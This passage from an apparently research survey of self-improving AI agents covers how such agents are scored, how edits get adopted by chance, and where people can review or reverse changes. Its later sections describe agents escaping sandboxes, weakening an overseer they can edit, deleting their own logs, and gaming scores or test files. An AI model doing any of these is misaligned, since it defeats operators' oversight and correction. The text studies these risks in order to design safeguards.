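They instead judge an agent by its descendants, using a measure they call CMP. It borrows the idea of a clade from biology, where the word means an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher than B individually, but A's clade has solved 70 of 180 tasks and B's has solved 93, so B is the more promising parent.

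The search also has to allow for clades with few results. As Liu and colleagues set out the method, it draws a random number for each agent from this distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw:

Beta(κ(1 + successes in the clade), κ(1 + failures in the clade))

The distribution centres roughly on the clade's success rate and narrows as results come in. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. The constant κ controls how much the search explores. By contrast, in the original Darwin Gödel Machine, each working child lowers the parent's chance of selection, whether the child is good or bad.

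Wang and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. This supports the view that selecting agents by current score had passed over good improvers, but it does not prove it, because descendants inherit their ancestor's tools for solving tasks as well as its tools for editing. A clade can do well because its founder passed on good task code, even if the founder was an ordinary improver. Imp@k can separate these two effects because it gives different improvers the same task agent, but each measurement requires a new search.

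The Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule was also designed by people, and the agents cannot change it. Liu and colleagues made another improvement of this kind, keeping the selection rule but changing the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems show the agent the log of one failed task. Theirs can add a log from a second task, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or the log of an unrelated agent that attempted the same task. They report better results than with single logs on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. With a small Qwen model, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. Some of the progress in self-improving agents has therefore come from researchers improving the fixed parts of the search.

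### How much a stronger improver adds

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger improver writes edits that produce a better agent. The agent fixed bugs in Go programs. It always ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and only the model that wrote the edits changed.

| Model writing the edits | Score on held-out tasks | Gain over the starting scaffold |
|---|---|---|
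| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% | 17.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.2% | 15.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.3% | 14.8 points |
| None (starting scaffold) | 18.5% | – |

GPT-OSS-20B is a small open model, much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it produced nearly the same gain. The scores have a standard deviation of roughly 9 points, so this experiment cannot rank the three improvers, but it does show that a weak improver was enough to get a large improvement.

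The reason seems to be that the agent's worst faults were easy to correct. It often edited the repository's test files while fixing a bug. Those edits caused a conflict when the grader applied its own tests to the same files, so even a correct fix scored zero. A single rule against editing test files solved this. A fixed analysis step had also sorted the failures by type before the improver saw them, so much of the diagnosis was already done.

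This result comes from one programming language and one task model, and harder faults might separate strong improvers from weak ones. An improver also needs some minimum ability. In STOP, repeated self-improvement raised accuracy with GPT-4 and lowered it with GPT-3.5. But if a modest improver can already find most of the available gains, making it better will not speed up later improvement much.

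Other results from the same experiments show that easy gains can run out quickly. With Claude Haiku 4.5 fixing C++ programs, the score on the practice tasks rose from 10% to 62.5% after the first round of edits, which introduced the rule about test files. The second round added a reminder to build the program and run the failing test, and the score reached 72.5%. The third extended the test-file rule to another kind of file, but the system discarded this change because it brought no improvement. The most common fault is usually the easiest to notice and the most valuable to fix, so an improver that fixes it first has less to gain afterwards.

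Yang and colleagues think scaffold edits mainly help a model use abilities it already has. Among the failures their methods could classify, they found no case where a new scaffold enabled a repair that the model could not otherwise have produced. GPT-5 mini rarely made mistakes that a rule could prevent, and its scores did not rise significantly in any of eight languages. If the model's ability sets the limit, a better improver may reach that limit sooner without raising it. But their searches lasted only three rounds, and they note that different kinds of edit might help on longer and more varied tasks.

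### Research agents that improve research agents

The most direct test of whether improvement compounds is to put an improved agent in charge of further improvement and compare it with the improver that produced it. The company Weco AI did this with AIDE², a system for improving AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it earns a higher average score on data the research agent never sees.

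One run lasted eight days and tested 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven of them, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole history of its attempts into its prompts. The final agent switched between five broad strategies and read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times smaller on the four benchmarks. On tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, the share of cases where the agent gained a high score without a matching real benefit also fell from 55% to 32%, although the search had not selected for this.

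Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the same human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all seven rewrites, so the improver was fixed, as in Meta Agent Search. The run shows that a strong fixed improver can keep finding useful edits for a long time, but it does not test whether an evolving improver would be faster.

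They addressed that question with an "ignition test", using the best agent from the first 50 steps as the improver in three new runs of 50 steps each. In three other runs, the human-designed agent remained the improver. All six runs began with the same research agent to improve. The average final scores were 0.780 with the discovered improver and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The discovered improver got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but the runs varied too much to establish that it was faster.

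The test sets a higher standard than the experiments that used a bare starting program as the fixed improver, because the human-designed agent was already good at the job. Matching it is an achievement for an agent that an automated search produced in days. But Srikanth and colleagues did not try the original, simpler research agent as an improver, so the test does not measure how much the accepted rewrites had improved the agent's ability to improve others. They consider the result inconclusive and say that doing enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. Each run of the outer loop tests dozens of research agents, and chance affects both the agents' work and the decisions about which to keep.

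## What an evaluation shows when the agent keeps changing

The ignition test by Srikanth and colleagues compared two ways of producing agents. Each of its six runs counts as only one result in that comparison, however many agents the run evaluated. To learn only how good one finished agent was, they could have just tested it on enough tasks.

### Three things a score can describe

| Object of the evaluation | Claim that the score can support | What the evaluator has to repeat |
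|---|---|---|
| One frozen agent | This version solves about half of all tasks like these | Tasks |
| A procedure that produces agents | Another search of this kind will probably produce an agent about this good | Whole searches |
| An agent together with its future edits | This agent will still work well after changing itself in use | Whole periods of use, with tests along the way |

A frozen agent is the easiest kind to evaluate. If the test tasks resemble the work people will give it, and the search never used those tasks, the score estimates how well that version will do. This holds whether a fixed designer or the agent's own predecessors wrote it.

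Claims about a search procedure need evidence from several searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% on SWE-bench is the score of the best agent from one search, and another search with the same settings might have ended higher or lower. An average over many searches can also hide bad outcomes, such as the 14 of 100 Gödel Agent trials that finished with a worse policy than they started with.

How well an agent performs as it keeps editing itself also depends on which tasks arrive, in what order, and with what feedback, and a test of the current version covers none of this. Even limiting the damage from each change gives weak protection, because the permitted losses add up, as Wei and colleagues show in a bound on forgetting. If each update may lower the score on older tasks by up to one point, version 30 could score 20 points lower on them than version 10.

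A good record does not guarantee further progress either. Cai, Zhang and colleagues prove this with a small example in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026). Two systems have the same model, starting agent, tests and first update, which raises the number of tasks solved from one to two out of four. The next update solves a third task in one system, but no later update changes any result in the other. The example is artificial, but no test of the first two versions on those tasks could tell the systems apart.

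### Luck over many updates

Suppose an agent proposes 20 changes that don't help, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 changes fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the agent has about a 64% chance of adopting at least one of them.

Many systems use a much weaker test than that. An agent that solves half of all tasks will not score exactly 50% on a sample of 50. Its score has a standard error of

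√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. For the difference between two versions, each measured on its own sample, the standard error is 10 points. An edit that truly adds 2 or 3 points is hard to see against this much noise. Reducing the error in a single score to one point would take 2,500 tasks.

If the system adopts any change that scores higher than a rerun of the current agent, it will adopt a change with no effect about 46% of the time, or about nine of the 20. If it instead tests all 20 and keeps the best, the winner will typically score about 63%, even though its true success rate is still 50%. Both figures assume the results are independent. Running the current and changed agents on the same tasks removes some of the noise, because a hard task is usually hard for both.

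ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, measured how often a system adopts edits that bring no gain. Small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed one edit to their prompt in each round. The system judged every edit on the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn then checked the decisions on 120 others. In runs with no large improvement to find, a system that kept any edit that raised the score adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. On the 120 other problems, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no gain.

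The weakest model lost 4.9 points this way. None of the changes the largest model adopted helped, but many had no effect, so its score ended where it started. Such changes need not harm the agent, but every change still puts an untested version into use.

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each decision as a series of bets. The current and changed agents attempt the same tasks, and the system ignores any task that both solve or both fail. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when only the changed agent succeeds, and shrinks by half when only the current agent does. The system adopts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but after one loss the changed agent needs ten wins in total.

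If the change is useless, each bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. This holds however often the system checks the result, so it can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the useless edits. PACE adopted only that improvement. With the largest model, PACE gained an average of 74 points with a standard deviation of 4, while the simple rule gained 54 points with a standard deviation of 30. PACE's caution is a disadvantage when gains are smaller. When the planted improvement was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and the simple rule gained all 18.

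The 5% limit applies to each decision, so an agent that tests 20 useless changes could still have a 64% chance of adopting at least one. To keep the risk for the whole run at 5%, the system has to divide that 5% among the tests, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* proposes. With 20 tests, the limit for each could be 0.25%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, present BranchCert, a method that reduces the testing such strictness requires. It compares a batch of candidates with the current agent, reuses scores from earlier rounds and stops when it can decide. In six recorded runs of a Qwen model rewriting its own prompt, it reached every decision after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores and made no errors. Its guarantee covers only a fixed table of tasks, so a candidate that beats the current agent on those tasks may not do so on new ones.

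### One final test or a test at every update

An offline search can badly overfit its validation tasks and still end with a sound measurement, because an overfitted winner will do worse on the held-out test tasks. But the operators can use those test tasks only once. If they resume the search after a poor result and then test on the same tasks again, the test results have begun to influence the design.

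An agent that updates itself in use has no final version, so test tasks cannot be held back until it is finished. If it uses the same test set to decide on every update, information from that set passes into later versions even when the agent never sees the tasks, because each change was kept partly for doing well on them. Wei and colleagues point out that neither keeping the tasks secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes this dependence on the test set. They note that two recent systems, Self-Harness and HarnessBank, reuse tasks in this way during their searches, although HarnessBank also has a separate final test.

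With fresh tasks in every round, they can bound the error over the whole run. Turned round to describe gains, their result is:

true gain ≥ measured gain − √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

Here K is the number of candidates per round, T the number of rounds, m the number of fresh tasks in each round, and δ the accepted chance of any error during the run.

Suppose an operator wants a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of error. Comparing one frozen candidate with the old agent takes about 2,400 tasks. Testing one candidate in each of 20 rounds takes about 4,800 tasks per round, or 96,000 in total. Making 20 comparisons only doubles the number of tasks needed per round, and the rest of the increase comes from using new tasks each time. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so real comparisons may need far fewer tasks, but each update would still need new ones.

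### A theory of reliable self-evolution

A change that fixes some failures can break tasks that used to work. Cai and colleagues set out when the repairs are sure to outweigh the damage. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails. The effect of a change on the overall score has two parts:

overall gain = L + (1 − Z) × average change on tasks that worked before

L is the contribution from the failed tasks, measured in points of the overall score. Let δ be a limit on the average size of the changes on tasks that worked before, with gains and losses both counted as positive. In the worst case all those changes are losses, so the change is sure to help if:

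L > (1 − Z)δ

For example, if an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change repairs a quarter of those failures, L is 10 points. If results on the other 60% move by at most 10 points on average, the agent loses at most 6 points there and gains at least 4 overall. If they could move by 20 points, the loss could reach 12 points and the condition would fail. The change might still be an improvement, since some of the movement could be upwards.

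Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so the system has to estimate them by running both agents several times on each validation task. Cai and colleagues' rule subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated gain and adopts the change only if the remainder, Δ, is positive. The rule guarantees a gain of at least Δ, up to a chosen probability of error. If those probabilities add up to 5% over all rounds, then with at least 95% probability the last agent beats the first by at least the sum of the Δs, even though each version influences the next.

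The theory therefore offers a way to make claims about version 30 when only version 10 exists, provided that every update in between passes this test. It requires several things:

- The reward lies between 0 and 1, and the evaluator stays the same.
- Users' tasks come from a stable mix that does not depend on which agent they are using.
- The system tests a change on different tasks from those that prompted it.
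- After each adoption, the system collects new reference tasks, because the old records show where the previous agent failed.

The rule also stops working when the agent becomes good enough. If each task is simply right or wrong and δ is 10 points, no further change can pass the rule once the agent fails fewer than about 9% of its tasks, even with perfect measurement. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, based on a candidate's measured losses, that can still accept improvements past this point. However, they prove that in the worst case, for a fixed failure rate, the minimum number of test runs grows in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

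#### When users' tasks change

The assumption of a stable mix of tasks fails when people bring new kinds of work. The agent itself can cause this change. For instance, once a coding agent becomes good at small fixes, its users may start asking it for whole features. A comparison on this month's tasks is still valid for those tasks, but the guaranteed gains can no longer simply be added together.

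Cai and colleagues extend the guarantee by subtracting an amount for drift in every round, even when the agent adopts no change. The amount is the share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn one round's mix into the next. Suppose an agent adopts five changes over 20 rounds, and each change has a guaranteed gain of 2 points. If 1% of the mix shifts in each round, the total deduction is 20 points, twice the guaranteed total gain of 10. This deduction is again a worst case, since the new tasks might be no harder than the old ones.

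If an agent's improvement can change what people ask for, then before adopting a modification the system needs an upper limit on how much those requests could shift, because data collected afterwards comes too late. An imperfect grader reduces the guarantee further. If its scores can differ by up to 2 points from what users would want, the guaranteed gain in usefulness is up to 4 points smaller.

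#### The experiment

Cai and colleagues tried their approach on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems in Python. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 288 scaffold changes, a third independently, a third by revising after reading run logs, and a third by revising after seeing both the logs and pass or fail results. To meet the target, a scaffold change had to contribute at least 5 points from failed tasks, with an average change of no more than 50 points on tasks that had worked. The system judged each scaffold change on 48 validation tasks, and Cai and colleagues then audited the working candidates on 56 other tasks, with three runs per task.

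In the audit, 37 of the 96 independent changes met the target, as did 25 of those written with logs and 33 of those written with results. Only two of the 288 changes passed validation, both from the independent group. One rejected change raised the number of successful audit runs from 56 to 89 out of 168. Its estimated contribution in validation was 14.6 points, but because there were so few tasks, the lower limit of that estimate was 3.8, below the required 5.

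The experiment shows how many useful changes a strict test can miss, but it gives less evidence about the theory's main guarantee. All the candidates competed against fixed current agents, so gains could not accumulate over a long series of adoptions. The target was also looser than the adoption condition. In the group that contained the rejected change, the current agent failed 39 of the 56 audit tasks. With δ at 50 points, L would have had to exceed about 15 points to rule out an overall loss.

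### Testing an agent at several points in its history

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how agents change as they learn, as well as how they end up. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, gives an agent five simulated trading tasks in sequence, based partly on real market data. The agent can revise its stored memories, skills or workflows after each task, but its model and tools stay fixed. Before the first task and after each update, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent and test it on separate tasks from which it cannot learn.

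The series come in three forms. In one, all five tasks are of the same kind, which shows whether the agent learns something it can apply to other tasks. In another, two tasks of one kind come before three of other kinds, which shows whether the agent keeps what it learned. In the last, a market pattern holds for three tasks and then changes, so the agent has to correct an outdated rule.

Lin and colleagues compared each learning agent with one that went through the same series without learning. They also tested the learning agents with their stored material switched off, to check that any improvement came from that material. One method, SkillOpt, finished 0.76 ahead of the non-learning agent on similar tasks but 0.27 behind when the market information or the opponents changed. SkillBoost, the best method, finished ahead in both cases, by 1.60 and 0.54 respectively.

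SkillBoost also improved on average at the first kind of task while learning the others, but its performance on that task fell in 21.3% of cases. SkillOpt forgot slightly less often than the non-learning agent's score fell by chance, but its losses were nearly twice as large. An average taken at the end would have hidden both problems. No method was reliably better at correcting outdated rules.

The researchers also examined the decisions to keep or reject changes and found that results on the validation tasks agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Adding safeguards against regressions halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Agreement with the unseen tasks did not improve, so the safeguards helped mainly by accepting fewer changes. Each series had only five updates, so the study cannot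 show what happens after thirty.

### How far the improvements carry over

SelfImprove-Bench tests whether an agent has learned something general or has only adapted to the tasks it practised. Xu and colleagues chose three pairs of games. Farm and Combat mainly require planning, Hero and Sweepmine require reasoning, and the Minecraft task and the maze game Astray require exploration. The agent plays a series of games and revises itself after each new one.

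Besides HyperAgents, the researchers tested ACE, which keeps a playbook of written advice, and AHE, which also revises tools and other scaffold code. The benchmark's five levels range from replays of familiar games to games that require a different ability.

| Level | Test games | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Games the agent has already played | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New games of the same type and difficulty | 16 of 18 |
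| G2 | Harder games of the same type | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | Games that need a different ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Scores fell in eight of the 18 combinations of method and game on replays, but in only two on new games. This difference may partly reflect which versions of the agent each level of evaluation compares. For a replay, the earlier score comes from the agent just before it first played that game, when it may already have improved. The other levels compare the starting agent with the final one. Replays therefore cover fewer updates, so chance can more easily outweigh a small gain. Still, a system that checks only new games could miss a real loss on familiar ones.

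Transfer between games could depend on the direction. Agents that practised on Hero improved at Sweepmine with all three methods, but agents that practised on Sweepmine got worse at Hero. Some transfers worked surprisingly well. For example, HyperAgents scored slightly higher on Farm after practising on Combat (1.191) than after practising on Farm itself (1.179). A score of 1 matches a plan from a simple search program.

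The ranking of methods also changed with difficulty. On new Farm games at the practice level, HyperAgents beat AHE by 1.179 to 1.080, but on harder ones AHE led by 1.069 to 0.942. AHE's lead on the harder games came entirely from its starting agent, which had scored 1.073 before any self-improvement, whereas HyperAgents had improved from 0.857 to 0.942.

A self-editing agent's score also depends partly on the tasks it practised on. HyperAgents scored 1.433 on new Combat games after practising on varied ones, but only 0.772 after practising on a single game repeatedly. On hard Combat games, it scored lower after practising on a series of steadily harder games (1.080) than after practising on varied games of medium difficulty (1.314).

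### What a fair comparison must hold equal

An outside designer and a self-editing agent can both produce a version to freeze and test on unseen tasks. A win for one version is evidence about the two approaches only if both had the same resources.

A comparison of the two approaches should use the same models, both for doing the tasks and for writing the edits. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, distinguish systems in which one model does both jobs from those that use a separate coding model as the optimizer. If the outside designer runs on a stronger model, it may win for that reason alone. A win by a smaller model can also mislead. Wei and colleagues cite a spreadsheet benchmark on which GPT-5.4 nano scored 77.58% with one optimization method, while the larger GPT-5.5 scored 76.20% with another. They caution that this does not show which would be better at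 equal cost.

An agent's cost has to include searching for the design, testing it and using it. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal as the highest success rate within a limit on tokens per task, with no regression from the starting scaffold on validation tasks. That limit leaves out the cost of finding the scaffold. A $1,000 search adds $1 per task if people use the scaffold for 1,000 tasks, but one cent if they use it for 100,000, so researchers comparing costs also have to state how many tasks they assume. Learning during use can also take many tokens. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SkillBoost achieved an overall gain 45.5% larger than SkillOpt's but used 2.4 times as many extra tokens.

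Both approaches should also receive the same feedback. Offline searches usually have automatic grades, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's instruction step even had access to the hidden tests, whereas an agent in use may get only an occasional complaint. Both approaches should also start from the same scaffold, or differences like AHE's head start on Farm will look like differences between methods.

A method that tries eighty versions has more chances to find a good one than a method that tries ten. An unseen final test removes the inflated score but not this advantage. The simplest solution is to give both methods the same amount of testing and let each decide how to use it. With BranchCert, for instance, a self-improving program completed three times as many rounds as one that ran every candidate on every task.

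Few existing comparisons meet these conditions. When Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, the two systems had different editing models, starting agents and numbers of rounds.

Comparing agents over months of use requires another control. If a self-editing agent overtakes a design frozen at the start, this may show only that updates help. The outside designer should also be able to issue new versions, on the same schedule and from the same logs. Researchers can then freeze copies of both agents at fixed intervals and test them on tasks that neither has used.

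## Where people can inspect, refuse or reverse a change

A test result is useful for oversight only if it arrives while someone can still stop the change. A frozen design or a successor edit leaves time between writing a change and relying on it, but a live edit may leave none.

### Following one change

In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, a model that was improving the scaffold of a small coding agent proposed raising the agent's limit from 12 turns per task to 18. The new version solved more of the development tasks but fewer of the validation tasks, and it exceeded a cap of 110,000 tokens per task. An automatic check rejected it.

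In a search for a frozen design, this proposal would be one candidate among many. Operators can read its code before it runs, and poor test scores can eliminate it. If it wins the search, they can still refuse to release it. After release, every user has the same 18-turn agent, and operators can undo the change by restoring the previous release.

An agent that makes successor edits writes the new limit into a copy of itself and keeps working under the old limit. Operators can refuse the change by never starting the copy. Undoing it is easy at first but gets harder once the copy has written successors, because they inherit the limit. A change can also spread between lines, as when SelfSearch agents copied a tool from the other line, so deleting the version that introduced it might not remove it everywhere.

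An agent that edits its own running code could raise its turn limit during turn 11 of a customer's task, and turn 13 would already depend on the new limit. People can refuse the edit only if the system pauses before activating it. Gödel Agent has no such pause. Exo has one, but code with a higher limit would pass its default build check. Restoring the old limit later would not undo anything the agent did in its extra turns.

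| Step | Frozen design | Successor edit | Live edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The improver writes the change | Operators can read the candidate and delete it | Operators can compare the copy with the original and discard it | Operators can refuse it only if the system pauses before activation |
| The change first runs | On test tasks in a sandbox, where operators can stop it | On test tasks, or as the improver in the next round | On a real task, where a user or monitor may interrupt it |
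| The change enters use | A person approves the release | A person or a rule decides to start the copy | It is already in use |
| Operators want to undo it | They reinstall the previous release | They restart the old version and check later versions for the same change | They restore the saved code, but the agent's actions remain |

Systems do not always use these opportunities. Xu built a system in which an agent edited its scaffold between batches of tasks, and a program decided whether to adopt the new version. To be adopted, the new version had to change only the scaffold, stay within a limit on added lines, and complete one task with a stand-in for the model. Neither a person nor the program checked whether it scored better than the old version.

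The number of changes to review differs too. A frozen design needs one release review. A search with 80 rounds and one new version per round needs 80 reviews if someone checks every candidate. An agent that edits itself in each of 500 tasks needs at least 500 reviews, or 1,640 at Live-SWE-agent's average of 3.28 tools per task.

At half an hour per review, 80 candidates would take 40 hours and 500 live edits would take 250. The single release review would probably take much longer than half an hour, since it has to cover everything the search changed. But once a design is frozen, giving the agent more tasks does not add to the review work, whereas an agent that keeps editing itself creates more to review for as long as it is in use.

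### Whether a search before release is easier to oversee

One argument for searching in advance is that approving one finished program seems easier than following an agent that keeps changing. This argument holds only if the released code stays the same, people can understand it, and the search that produced it does no harm.

The first premise is true of the scaffold, but a frozen agent with a shell can still write new programs and run them. Before release, reviewers can establish which files and network addresses the agent can reach, but they cannot inspect scripts it has not yet written. The agent therefore needs a sandbox as well as a review.

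Whether people can understand the code is less certain. Xu's agents each started as a single file of 49 lines. After five rounds of editing, they had between 221 and 1,086 lines, depending on the model. A programmer can read that much code but may not see how it affects an agent's behaviour. In a later round, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks. Its GAIA2 score fell from 47% to a final 38% over two rounds. The agent had just read the records of 60 tasks, none from that category, so a person reading the same records would have had no example of the problem either.

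Smaller edits make review easier. Xu allowed at most 500 new lines in the first round and reduced the limit to 100 by the fifth, because earlier runs without a limit had accumulated rules that suited only individual tasks. The five rounds could still add 1,500 lines in total, and deletions do not count towards the limits.

An agent can also explain its edits. In one *Hyperagents* run, the improver kept a file that described a problem it had found, the likely cause and its solution. Such a file helps a reviewer see where to look, but the explanation comes from the same program as the edit and may be wrong.

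The third premise, that the search does no harm, is open to doubt because a search has to run its candidates to find out which are good. Up to 80 unapproved programs may run before anyone reviews the winner. Zhang and colleagues ran their candidates in containers with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. They also logged and published every prompt, tool call and code change.

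These precautions work only if the code can't escape the container. If candidates contained code to bypass it at the 0.42% rate found for GPT-4 in STOP, a search with 80 candidates would have about a 29% chance of producing at least one such candidate. GPT-4 is an old model and the rate for current models may be quite different, but a fault that is rare in any one candidate becomes much more likely over a long search.

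The argument still supports the narrower claim that, if editing finishes before release, people can judge the final version before anyone depends on it. That benefit comes from the timing, so it also applies to an agent that edits itself, provided it finishes before release.

### What designers keep out of the agent's reach

Designers can also make some components uneditable, so nobody has to check each edit for changes to them. In the main experiments with DGM-Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues kept five components fixed.

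| Fixed component | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Agents rewriting the program that scores them | Tricks that score well without doing the job |
| Task data | Agents replacing hard tasks with easy ones | Overfitting to the training tasks |
| Language model | Gains from switching to a stronger model | More calls to the same model |
| Number of rounds | A search that extends itself | More expensive rounds, up to a time limit |
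| Rule for choosing parents | Agents deciding which versions the search builds on | Agents attracting selection with misleading scores |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the first two gaps. They write that hiding the final test tasks prevents answers from leaking directly, but that an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the tasks that guide the search.

In a supplementary experiment, where agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, the final agents scored 0.491 across paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. These differences were not statistically significant.

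The editable rule was also harder to follow. One version combined an agent's score with bonuses for diversity, recency and elite performance. Several runs increased exploration when progress stalled, and one of them raised the weight on exploration by 40%. A reviewer who wanted to know why the search had picked a certain parent would have had to work through a formula that the previous round might have changed. Since the experiment could not establish a gain from the editable rule, it did not justify making oversight harder.

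Zhang and colleagues consider the fixed parts a limitation as well as a protection, because the system cannot improve how it selects and tests its agents.

In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues use the fixed runtime to limit what an agent can do while it edits. Each editing session allows at most 513 model calls and 512 tool steps within four hours, with no network access. The limits apply to the whole session, so an agent cannot reset them by restarting the loop.

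The runtime also stores the agent's reasoning, actions and results outside the repository, and the search saves the code from before and after each edit. Agents can read the records of earlier sessions but cannot change them. A reviewer can therefore see what changed and how the agent arrived at the change. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which commercial coding agents lacked this protection and could alter or delete their own logs.

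But after each session, the runtime checks only that the new agent meets a basic contract, such as providing the interface that other programs use to start it. An agent could add a tool that silently discards error messages and still pass. The limits on calls and time would also do little to prevent a harmful action that takes one command.

#### SICA's overseer

Robeyns and colleagues tried to catch problems while the agent was working. SICA's overseer, a second model, checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default, or when certain events occur. It reads a summary of what each agent and sub-agent has done, including messages, tool calls, times and costs, with long passages cut. It judges whether they are making progress, repeating themselves or straying from the task.

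The overseer is instructed to warn an agent at least once before cancelling it, and to explain the cancellation to the parent agent afterwards. In an example from Robeyns and colleagues, a sub-agent kept looping while trying to install a program and ignored a warning. The overseer cancelled it, advised the parent to give clearer instructions next time, and scheduled another check for ten seconds later. People can follow the same events on a web page.

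This arrangement suits slow failures, such as an agent wasting an hour on a bad approach. One round of self-improvement can take about an hour, which allows for 120 scheduled checks. The arrangement is less suited to sudden failures, because a harmful command could finish well before the next check. In one published record of SICA improving itself, nearly every tool call finished in under four seconds.

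SICA can edit the overseer for its next version, so the search might favour a weaker overseer. SICA's utility rewards low cost, and checking less often would save money if the overseer's calls count towards the total. Robeyns and colleagues, whose benchmarks measured only capability, suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each version has to pass before it can write the next.

#### Written rules and enforced limits

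A rule in a prompt is much weaker than a limit that software enforces. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's tests, an optimizer wrote a file of rules for the agent, and the first rule told the agent not to finish a task without making changes and testing them. On 20 held-out tasks, the share of runs that ended without verification rose from 15% to 30%. When code blocked such endings, the share was zero. The rise may be due to chance because there were so few tasks, but the written rule did not stop the behaviour.

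That check was part of the editable scaffold, so a later edit could have removed it. For this reason, Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing logs and grading scripts where the agent cannot write to them, and never giving an edited version wider access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. An agent could still misuse the access it already has. For example, if it needs to send email for its work, these limits will not stop it from sending the wrong message.

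### Letting the agent propose and something else decide

Some 2026 work proposes a middle course between freezing an agent and letting it change itself freely. The agent, or another program that studies its work, can propose changes while the agent is in use, but a separate process decides whether to adopt them. In the version that Fu and colleagues describe, the cycle works like this:

1. The system records how the working agent handles its tasks, including tool calls, edited files, costs, permission requests and errors.
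2. A second agent, which they call the Evolution Agent, looks for recurring failures in these records and traces them to a part of the scaffold.
3. The Evolution Agent proposes a change, such as a clearer tool description or a new check.
4. The system tests the changed scaffold in a sandbox, on held-out tasks or replays of recorded ones.
5. It adopts the change only if reliability, cost or safety improves and the tasks that the old version solved still work.

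Fu and colleagues would also require a person to approve any change to permissions, network access, credential handling, deployment, or the rules for human review. Including the review rules is important because otherwise an automatic change could remove the approval requirement, allowing the other changes to be made without approval.

Operators can then introduce an accepted change through a staged release, a common software practice. They might send 25 of the next 500 tasks to the new version and the rest to the old one. This small trial could reveal a crash or a sudden rise in cost. It could not reliably detect a small loss of accuracy, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points on 25 tasks. If a change helps one model and harms another, Shah and Kathrotia suggest limiting its reach by putting it in a separate adapter for the model that benefits.

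Operators can undo a bad change by returning to an earlier version, but to undo it fully they also have to remove any notes or tools the bad version saved, or the old code may load them. Undoing a whole version can also discard useful improvements. The faulty GAIA2 rule came in the second of two rounds that together raised the agent's score on tasks involving images by 10.42 points. Returning to the version before that round might have lost some of this gain, while deleting only the rule would have kept it.

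Shah and Kathrotia warn that when operators tighten their safety or permission rules, the scores of archived versions still reflect the old rules. A version that once passed could now be unacceptable, so operators need to test it again before returning to it.

#### The cost of waiting

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment gives some idea of the trade-offs of a separate decision. With a check after each edit, the search used 100 test runs and rejected one of four edits. A search without these checks used 24 runs. The resulting agents solved 16 and 17 of 40 held-out tasks, so the checks caused no clear loss of ability. The checked agent also used about a tenth as many tokens per task, enough to make up for its search in fewer than 100 tasks. But the search with checks also had a token cap and changed one part of the scaffold at a time, while the other search rewrote all four parts at once, so the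 checks may not explain all of the savings.

That search took place before deployment, so it does not show what users lose while a change waits for approval. The loss depends on how long the change is needed. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day and a fault in its scaffold spoils 5% of them, a two-day review of the repair would allow ten more failures, which may be acceptable. But Live-SWE-agent wrote a tool to read library catalogue records for the bug it was fixing at that moment, so approval two days later would have been useless.

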